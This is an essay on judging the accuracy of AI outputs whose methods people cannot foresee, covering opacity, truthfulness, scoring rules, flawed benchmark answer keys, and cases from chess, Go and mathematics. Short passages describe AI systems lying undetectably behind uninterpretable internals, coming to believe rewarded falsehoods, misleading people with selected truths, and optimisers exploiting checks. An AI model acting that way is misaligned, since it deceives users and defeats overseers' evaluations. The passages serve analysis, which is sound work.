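# What counts as accurate output from an AI system when people cannot foresee its methods

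## What is being judged, and why an unforeseen method makes judging harder

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, forecast events, draw up plans, play games, write programs and prove theorems. People usually judge whether this work is accurate by comparing it with something they already know or by checking how it was produced. Neither is easy when a system uses a method that its makers did not predict and cannot follow. The result may well be correct, but people then need another reason to believe it.

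Mathematicians faced this situation in November 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The work of multiplying two n-by-n tables grows roughly as n to some power, which is 3 with the textbook method. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post on his theoretical computer science blog, Aaronson (2026) recalled that colleagues had often told him confidently that the answer was 2. He thinks people may need years to understand the proofs now coming from AI companies. In the meantime, proofs can be checked with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Aaronson assumes that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct until someone gives him a reason to doubt it.

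### What counts as a mistake

An output is whatever a system delivers for use, and what counts as a mistake depends on the kind of output. An answer to a factual question is mistaken when it is false. A probability is harder to fault, because a forecast that gives rain a 70 per cent chance may be good even if the day stays dry. A mistake shows only over many forecasts, for instance when rain falls on 40 of the 100 days given a 70 per cent chance.

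A chess move is a mistake when it turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, even if the opponent fails to notice. A plan is wrong when carrying it out would not achieve what the person wanted, or would have consequences the person would not accept. A program is wrong if it gives the wrong result for any input, even one that no user has tried yet. A proof fails if one step does not follow, though the theorem may still be true.

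Some mistakes appear only when a system is used in a new setting. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on Flight 501, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included modules from the older Ariane 4. One of them converted the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, and Ariane 5 flew too fast for the number to fit. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, so whether it was mistaken depends on which rocket it was for.

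### Four meanings of "accurate"

A person who calls an output accurate may mean that it is true, that it serves its purpose, that its source is usually right, or that someone is justified in believing it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is revising, has separate terms for the first three. Accuracy is closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Validation is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a particular intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Philosophers who write about trusting a source usually use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean how often the source gives true outputs over a stated range of cases.

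The second half of NIST's definition of accuracy matters in practice because tests compare an output with a reference answer that is treated as true. If the reference answer is wrong, a system can score well by repeating the error.

Ordinary examples show that something can be accurate in one sense but not in another. A hospital manager who asks how to shorten a waiting list may be told that having fewer patients would shorten it, which is true but useless. A carpenter who takes π to be 3.14 uses a false value but still cuts a round table top that fits. A weather service with an excellent record can get tomorrow's forecast wrong, and people who relied on that record would have had good reason to believe the false forecast.

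Durán would extend "accuracy" further, to cover the correctness, robustness and reliability of the procedures behind an output as well as its match with actual outcomes. But then a correct answer from a poor procedure would no longer count as accurate, and people would need another word to say that it is correct. Durán himself grants that an output that matches the facts by luck is not an error. It seems better to keep "accurate" for the output and to assess the procedure separately.

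### Being right and being known to be right

What makes an output accurate is a separate question from how anyone can tell that it is. OpenAI's matrix proof was already valid or invalid before anybody ran it through Lean, and the check changed only what mathematicians were entitled to believe about it.

Durán uses a student in a mathematics exam to make a related point. A student who guesses the right answer without understanding the problem has a true answer and no justification for it. Another student understands the principles well and, on one question, guesses wrong. Her answer is false, but a classmate who knew her record would have had good reason to copy it. (Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, is a version of the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that is usually right.)

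In some fields, nobody can compare the output directly with the truth. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that made the first direct image of a black hole's shadow. The telescopes sample the source so sparsely that many very different images would fit the data. Astronomers cannot visit the region around the black hole to check whether the published image resembles it, so they have to judge the image indirectly, for example by seeing whether independent methods of analysis agree.

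People arguing about AI often confuse whether an answer is true with whether to believe it. Someone might object, for example, that an answer cannot be accurate because nobody knows how the system got it. That is a fair reason to doubt the answer, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is true.

### Opaque processes

A process that people cannot follow is usually called "opaque", and most philosophical work on the subject starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, all of "the epistemically relevant elements of the ...". Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a proof that is opaque to a student in October may be clear to her by June. He also calls a process essentially opaque to X when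 X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements, so that more study would not help. He holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is too vague to define opacity, because a computation has no single natural division into steps. If the steps of a climate simulation are the model's states at each date, there are few enough for a scientist to know the result of each, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had revised the definition in 2018, calling a process opaque to a person who cannot survey all the steps of the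 justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the process's correctness by hand, and finds the definition clearer but too narrow. He proposes that opacity is a matter of degree, namely how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

These accounts agree that a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for judging its result, and that definition is enough for discussing how outputs are judged. It also matters who that person is. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three situations. In the first, a customer may not know why a system refused her a credit card, but the bank could find out. In the second, which applies to many neural networks, the experts do not know either. In the third, which Müller calls deep opacity, the experts could not find out even with their best efforts.

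### Unforeseeable results

Opacity and unpredictability often occur together and are easily confused, but each can occur without the other. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists unpredictability for users among the possible effects of opacity.

The proof of the four-colour theorem was an opaque process with a foreseen result. Mathematicians had conjectured since the nineteenth century that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, so few people were surprised when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it. But nobody could survey the proof, because it relied on a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations each had a certain property. Beisbart notes that no human being could do this by hand in a reasonable time.

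Langton's ant, a toy computer model from 1986, is the reverse. An "ant" sits on a grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. For roughly 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular scatter of black and white. Then it begins a 104-step cycle that repeats endlessly and carries it across the grid. Anyone can check each step on squared paper, but nothing in the two rules suggests this outcome. Nobody has proved that the ant ends up in this cycle from every finite starting pattern.

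People can also see a method in full and still find that it looks like nonsense. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing the sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over a surface, but the sketch would make no sense to them because seeing why it works takes facts that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky adds that a system can be unpredictable without being cleverer than people, since it may just be searching among options that people find hard to handle.

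An output that contradicts a long-standing expectation is not necessarily wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. A reader who took the contradiction as a sign of a mistake would have rejected a correct result.

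An unforeseen method does take away the chance to prepare. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that engineers who build a nuclear reactor envision particular events, such as a valve failing, and design the reactor so that none of them is catastrophic. That works only for events the engineers can picture in advance. People can still predict where a system will end up without predicting how, as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could, but such a prediction needs a different kind of support.

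### Why optimisation produces unforeseen methods

Optimisation is a search for whatever scores highest on a given measure. In one simple form, a program generates candidates, scores each one, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. The people in charge choose the measure but not the winning candidate, and the search does not tend to favour familiar methods unless the measure rewards them.

Müller describes a similar difference between two ways of training a system. In supervised learning, people tell the system whether each output is correct or show it good examples. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a broader target, such as winning a game of Go, and people don't judge each move. Reinforcement learning leaves more room for moves that no person would have suggested.

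Mathematicians have used this kind of optimisation on open problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic scorer ranks them, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 of them, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest. The team found that it did better when their prompts included encouragement like "You can do this". Gómez-Serrano said they do not know why, but they could still compare its solutions with the best known ones.

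A high score is only as reliable as the measure behind it, because a search can find an output that passes a check without doing what the check was meant to confirm. This is called exploiting the check.

### A faster program

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to speed up one of her company's programs. The system returns new code that runs twice as fast and passes all 200 of the company's tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with a reference answer. The engineer can read the code, but she does not recognise the method and cannot say why it works.

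The computation inside the AI system that produced the code is opaque to the engineer and probably to everyone else. The code itself is only unfamiliar, and she can inspect it. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. The engineer has the code and can record as many runs as she likes, but she doesn't understand how the algorithm works as a whole. Whoever wrote the 200 tests also probably had the old method's weak points in mind, and the new method may have different ones.

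The engineer's case is invented, but a similar one is real. Since 1965 the standard way of computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has taken on the order of N log N operations for N samples. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that about N times the square root of log N are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard theoretical model. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. The engineer has no proof covering every input, only tests on 200 of them. But the Fourier proof is about the number of operations in an idealised circuit, so it does not show whether any MRI scanner would run faster.

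People apply five standards to outputs like the engineer's new code. Three concern what makes an output accurate:

- Matching the facts: an output is accurate if what it states, or implies about the world, is true.
- Achieving the goal: an output is accurate if using it brings about the result that the person wanted.
- Passing a check: an output is accurate if a test suite, proof checker or similar procedure confirms that it meets a specification, an explicit statement of what it must satisfy.

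Two concern when a person is entitled to accept an output, whether or not it later proves right:

- A reliable source: a person may accept an output if it comes from a source that is usually right in cases of that kind.
- Sound reasoning: a person may accept an output only if the reasoning that led to it holds up.

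## Accurate means matching the facts

Lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. A metallurgist who gives that figure is right, and so are a schoolboy who guesses it and an AI system that reaches it by a method nobody understands. People who take truth as the standard of accuracy judge an output only by whether what it states or implies is true.

Defining accuracy as matching the facts is attractive when a method is opaque, because the method doesn't affect whether the output is accurate. The arrangements of points that an OpenAI model found in May 2026 disprove Erdős's conjecture because they have more pairs exactly one unit apart than it allows. The conjecture would still be false if mathematicians disliked how the model found them or never learned how it did.

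The same standard of truth also applies to people and machines. People can check an AI system's answer about the melting point of lead without settling whether the system thinks or understands, and someone comparing the system with a human expert can mark both against the same answer key.

The other standards also depend on truth. A reliable source is one whose outputs are usually true. Mathematicians run a proof checker to find out whether a theorem is true. Even "the plan worked" is a claim about what happened. Without the idea of truth, it would be hard to explain why a good track record or a valid proof matters.

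Some outputs, such as a chess move, are not true or false themselves, but they usually come with a claim that is, such as "this move keeps the win." The engineer's faster program comes with the claim that it gives the right result on every input. That claim is true or false regardless of what her 200 tests find.

### Truthful and honest systems

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, worked out this position for systems that make statements in ordinary language. They need very little theory of truth to do it. For their purposes it is enough that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They then define three properties, where S is any statement:

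- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truth. Suppose a navigation assistant has last month's map and tells a driver that a bridge is open when it closed yesterday. The assistant is honest (if it has beliefs at all), but its statement is false and the driver ends up at a barrier. A statement can also be true but dishonest. This would happen if an assistant that "believes" the bridge is closed told the driver it was open, and the bridge had reopened that morning.

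Evans and colleagues would judge AI systems mainly by truthfulness, partly because nobody has a good way to find out what a system believes. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make it so hard to interpret that no inspector could show it believed something other than what it said. Large systems make the problem worse. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, the company has misled the public even though she has not lied. A network of AI programs could also mislead people without containing an identifiable liar.

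Evans and colleagues also worry that training for honesty might produce what they call strategic delusion. If developers reward a system for saying something false and also penalise it for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both incentives by coming to believe the falsehood. An inspector would still catch the error by comparing the statement with the world, but not by comparing it with the system's beliefs.

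A system could be truthful in this narrow sense and still be useless, since one that never states anything never states a falsehood. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to increase both the chance that a system's statements are true and the chance that it will state a given truth when asked. A system could also mislead people with carefully chosen truths. To counter this, the researchers propose letting users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A truthful system would have to answer correctly or decline, and declining would itself be suspicious.

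They would hold AI systems to stricter rules than people, tolerating fewer falsehoods and penalizing them more readily. But what makes a statement true is the same for both.

### Scoring a probability

One dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain, so forecasters use a score to compare probabilities with what happened. The usual one is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

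Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. The forecaster can report that figure or some other, and the average penalty over many such days depends on which:

| Reported chance | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

When the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives the lowest average penalty, and the same holds for any other chance. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true chance.

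Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome keeps a forecaster from improving her score by pretending to be certain. If the penalty were just the distance, and the event had a 0.7 chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

The Brier score uses only forecasts and outcomes, so nobody needs to know the true chance of an event to calculate it. In the previous section's example, the forecast was 70 per cent on each of 100 days and it rained on only 40 of them, which gives an average penalty of 0.33. A forecast of 40 per cent every day would have reduced the penalty to 0.24. The calculation is the same whether the forecasts came from a physical model of the atmosphere or a neural network that nobody can follow.

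A low penalty can reflect easy questions as well as skill, though. A forecaster in the Sahara who forecasts a 0% chance of rain every day will get a lower penalty than an excellent forecaster in Glasgow, so people should compare forecasters' scores only on the same events.

### Scoring an answer

Most tests of AI systems ask for answers instead of probabilities, and errors in the reference answers distort the scores.

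Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with one correct answer, but 5 of the reference answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95 per cent. A system that scores 97 per cent must have given at least two wrong answers that match the wrong reference answers, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the questions or saw the answers during training. Anyone choosing between the two systems by score would pick the less accurate one.

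This matters in practice because wrong reference answers are common in Humanity's Last Exam, one of the best-known AI tests. It has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, wanted a harder test because leading models were already scoring above 90 per cent on popular ones, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of their paper in Nature. Experts submitted questions, and a question could go forward only if it stumped the leading AI models of the time (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Expert reviewers then looked at it, but they did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

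Keeping only the questions that models get "wrong" makes a test harder, and it also collects bad reference answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong reference answers. If the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive. The models will fail to match nearly all of the 50 wrong answers, some of them because the models are right, so nearly all 50 survive too. The share of bad questions has gone from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent, and nobody has been especially careless. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them.)

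Outsiders soon found errors in the real exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools. Its experts and software compared answers with the published literature and judged about 29 per cent of those in biology and chemistry to be wrong or misleading. Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, then ran their own check. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the reference answers overall and about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health, or 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to count. So the audits differ partly because of how much disagreement they required to call an answer wrong.

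A larger audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and AI models check all 2,500 items. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More than 668 of the answers were right, because many items needed changes only to the notation or to the worked solution, which does not affect the score.

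One of Zhai and colleagues' corrections concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small model draft the next few words and a larger one accept or reject them. The exam question was how often the larger model should accept if the same model did both jobs. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that a graphics chip rounds its numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because the chance of acceptance depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is 1 for identical models. Their correction seems fair for the mathematical algorithm, but on a real chip the rate might well be slightly below 1. The exam had not made clear which of the two it meant.

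The corrections changed scores substantially. On the items where Zhai and colleagues had revised the question or the answer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 per cent. On the whole text-only exam it rose from 33 to 43 per cent. Models had also looked more overconfident than they were. On the revised items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28, because some of its confident answers had been wrongly marked as mistakes.

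The size of these gains is uncertain because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find the faulty items and suggest repairs. This may have pulled the new reference answers towards what models tend to say. Human experts made the final decisions, but often with a model's answer in front of them.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. Opus and Astra each answered 78 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58 and 50 per cent of the knowledge questions, respectively. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model has one attempt, without tools, and another language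 model checks whether its answer is equivalent to the reference answer. This adds another source of error, because the marking model could reject a correct answer in an unusual form.

The leading models scored only about 8 or 9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent using tools. If every reference answer that experts disputed is wrong, a system that was always right would score about 85 per cent. Models are getting close enough to that figure for the wrong reference answers to matter. A score of 90 per cent would be a reason to check for memorised answers.

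### What a score covers

Even with perfect reference answers, a score only measures how a system did on the questions in the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance, which is how well a system did on a particular test, from capability, which is whatever in the system explains that result. A system that solves 80 per cent of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50 per cent, but if all the mazes were tiny, both may still be bad at solving mazes. Burden argues that people evaluate systems to predict how they will do later, and an average score is weak evidence for that without some account of how hard the questions were.

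Reference answers are most trustworthy when the questions are easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 elementary prompts for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People can confirm that the answer is four without expert help. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to be correct consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. There is little doubt that the models, rather than the reference answers, were wrong. But counting mugs is much simpler than the work for which people would want an AI system with methods they can't follow.

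### Diagnoses, and a legal duty

Facts are harder to check in medicine because they are inside a patient. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that tested its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's own account of the study, reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

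"Right" here has to mean matching the diagnosis on record. The journal prints a final diagnosis with each of these cases, often confirmed by a biopsy or another decisive test. In an earlier version of the test, described in 2025, Microsoft researchers used the published diagnosis as the reference answer and had a language model grade how closely each proposed diagnosis matched it.

That is a better reference answer than most in Humanity's Last Exam, since it usually rests on something that doctors found in the patient. It could still be incomplete, for instance if the patient had a second disease that nobody looked for. The comparison is fair, though, because Microsoft scored the physicians and the system against the same record. The physicians scored low partly because the journal chooses puzzling cases to publish.

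Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it for as long as they are in use, but the Act doesn't define accuracy. Providers will have to state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. They could presumably report agreement with reference answers without showing how many of those answers are right. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

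### When nobody has the facts

Truth is an easy standard to apply to a claim about the melting point of lead, but it is harder to apply to a forecast for 2050 or a claim on which informed people disagree.

Some claims can't be checked against the facts until later. If a system gives the chance of snow in Oslo on a particular day next year, people can wait for that day and score the forecast. To judge it sooner, Evans and colleagues suggest comparing it with the usual weather there on that date. This is sensible, but it tests the forecast against another estimate instead of the fact, so a system that used information the evaluators lacked would look wrong until the day came.

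Other questions may never be settled, such as how common life is in the universe or how minimum wages affect employment. For these, Evans and colleagues would look at how confidently the system speaks. They would object to a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but allow a hedged one that mentions the disagreement. They would even let a system suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They recognise that developers might put so many caveats in every answer that users would learn to skip them.

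Test-writers have less room to hedge because they need a single answer to mark against. The 689 uncertain items in Humanity's Last Exam show how often they may not have one. Reviewers could usually decide whether a suspect answer was right in mathematics, but about three quarters of the suspect items in engineering and the humanities stayed uncertain. This is partly because the auditors chose not to try to repair items in fields where correctness is hard to establish. Marking a system on an uncertain item measures whether it agrees with whoever wrote the question.

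Because nobody knows every truth, Evans and colleagues propose penalising negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. The rule is workable, but it is about whether a statement is justified rather than whether it is true. A system that had stated as fact in 2025 that Erdős's unit distance conjecture was false would have been right but negligent, because nobody then had good grounds for saying so. A system that repeats a well-supported error is not negligent. The rule also works only if evaluators can tell what the evidence supports, which gets harder when the system can draw on knowledge they lack.

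Truth seems right as an account of what makes an output accurate, but of limited use as a test, because people can apply it directly only where they can find out the facts independently. Agreement with experts can't replace it elsewhere, because experts can be wrong. Suppose someone had written a test in 2025 that asked for the lowest possible exponent for multiplying matrices, and had taken the answer from Aaronson's confident colleagues. The reference answer would have been 2, and a system that answered 9/4 would have lost the mark. If accuracy meant agreement with experts, that marking would have been right at the time. By the standard of truth, the reference answer was wrong from the start, even though nobody could have known.

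## Accurate means achieving the goal

By this standard, an output is accurate if it gets the person what she wanted, however strange the method was. A passenger who reaches the airport in time for her flight has no complaint about an unfamiliar route. The standard is attractive because people can judge a result even when they can't judge the method. Hardly anyone can say for certain which move is best in a complicated chess position, but everyone can see who won at the end of the game.

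### What Deep Blue's programmers could predict

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue to explain how people can trust a system whose behaviour they can't foresee. They start by contrasting it with a toaster. The designer of a toaster pictures how a slice of bread will react to a heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's head, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, the toaster heats that too, and the cloth may catch fire.

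Deep Blue's programmers could not have entered a move for every chess position, because there are far too many. Even with unlimited time, they would have entered the moves they thought good. None of them was a world champion, so the program would have played no better than they did, and Kasparov would have beaten it. To build a program that could win, they had to give up knowing which moves it would play.

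Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its local behaviour, such as how it would answer a particular attack on its king, because the program traced the consequences of moves more accurately than they could. But they had built it to look for wins, so they could still be confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions that are winning under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local criterion".

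The programmers gave up slightly less than this suggests. In the second game of the match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from an opening book, a store of moves that people had prepared. It then drew on a database of grandmasters' games until about move 19. But most of the game came after that, so the argument still holds.

Yampolskiy (2019) proves the point more generally in *Unpredictability of AI*. Suppose a person could always predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. The proof rules out complete prediction but not partial prediction. Even a beginner can predict that Kasparov will avoid checkmate on the next move if he can. Someone could also have predicted Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of it, but the copy would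 have worked out the moves, not the person.

### Knowing the destination but not the route

Yudkowsky has made the same argument about people. He imagines visiting a distant city, where a friend offers to drive him to the airport. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. Yet he is sure enough of arriving to get into the car, and he would be just as sure if the friend lived in another district and took completely different roads. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

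Yudkowsky also imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky plays about two games of chess a year, so for either player he would predict whichever move looked best to him. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict the next move, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will probably win. A draw or a loss would count against his belief.

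A surprising move can come from skill or from chance. Yudkowsky shows this by inventing another opponent, a computer that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he assigns to Kasparov's possible moves in each position. His forecasts for the two are identical on every turn, but he would easily beat the computer and easily lose to Kasparov. When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed, whereas the same move from the computer is probably a blunder.

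Kasparov may have misread a surprise in this way. He was winning the first game of the 1997 match when Deep Blue made a very odd move. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program had been calculating how to prolong the game and switched to something completely different at the last second. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, in The Conversation, reports that one of the designers said a glitch stopped the program from choosing any move it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov supposedly took this for deep strategy. Boyd, an engineer who presents a radio series on invention, reports the writer Nate Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, but adds that nobody will ever fully know how it affected his play.

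### Move 37

The best-known case of an AI method that experts doubted comes from Go, a game in which two players try to surround territory by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but players normally make them nearer the edge. One English-language commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply, and he resigned after move 211.

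Someone who judged the move by its result would say the experts were wrong. Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, goes further in *From games to biology and beyond*, calling the move "decisive" because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

Analysis with stronger programs has since supported a more modest verdict. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that one of them, KataGo, would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same move as AlphaGo. KataGo's main developer says in an online thread, *What was so great about Move 37*, that he thinks the move was good but not the only good one. KataGo's evaluation of the position hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, so the move did not decide the game. A recent version of KataGo's neural network gives it a probability of about 25 per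 cent before any search, which makes it a fairly natural choice for the program now.

The developer's account seems better supported than Hassabis's, because it compares the move with the alternatives. Hassabis only describes what happened afterwards, and AlphaGo might have won without the move. KataGo can also be wrong. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis from the University of Alberta, tested it on endgames for which perfect play is known, and it succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its matches against an exact solver. But endgames demand precise calculation, which the developer regards as the weakest part of such programs. Move 37 depended on general judgement about the whole board, at which these programs are much stronger than people.

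Another move in the same game shows why it helps to know a system's exact goal. AlphaGo's goal was to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. The professional player An Younggil suggested afterwards that AlphaGo's slack-looking moves might be a sign that the game was already won. A commentator who assumes that a player wants the biggest lead will mark such moves as errors.

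### Suggestions that people test afterwards

AlphaGo's moves took effect as soon as they were played, but in science people can often test what a system suggests before they rely on it. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that in such cases the system's opacity need not matter. He uses an old distinction between discovery (how someone comes by an idea) and justification (what entitles people to believe it). If a neural network's output only suggests where to look, people need to justify only the finding they eventually reach, and they can do that by other means.

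One of his cases concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and come from the shape of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds might be connected but did not know precisely how.

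In 2021 a team of mathematicians and DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, much better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the invariants were related. The team then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. It was most sensitive to three: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ.

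The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured that it was close to twice the signature, with a limit on the gap that depended on the knot's volume. Then they went looking for exceptions and constructed knots that broke the conjecture. They revised it and proved the new version. For every knot K of the kind called hyperbolic,

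|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, c is a fixed constant, and vol and inj are two more geometric measurements of the space around the knot, its volume and its injectivity radius.

The network doesn't appear in the proof, so the theorem would still be true if the network had been right 78 per cent of the time for a bad reason. Someone might object that the team looked inside the network to work out which inputs mattered. Duede answers that the inputs were already in plain view, and that the team could have found the important ones more slowly by trying different combinations.

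Duede's argument works well for knots because mathematicians could test a hint independently, by proof, and a wrong hint would only have wasted their time. An accuracy of 78 per cent is high enough for a hint, though it would be far too low for a theorem. Go players can use AlphaGo similarly. Lee (2024) writes in *8 years later* that players around the world have used it to look for new moves and strategies, which they can try over the board.

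Duede acknowledges a limit to his argument. People need a justification for treating an opaque output as a finding in its own right or basing a high-stakes decision on it, and the opacity may prevent them from having one. Researchers can treat a network's idea for a new drug as a hint until the trials are over, but a doctor who has to treat a patient tonight may not have time to test a network's advice first.

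### One success can be luck

If a man is advised to bet his rent money on a single number at roulette, and he wins, he has achieved his goal, but few people would call the advice accurate.

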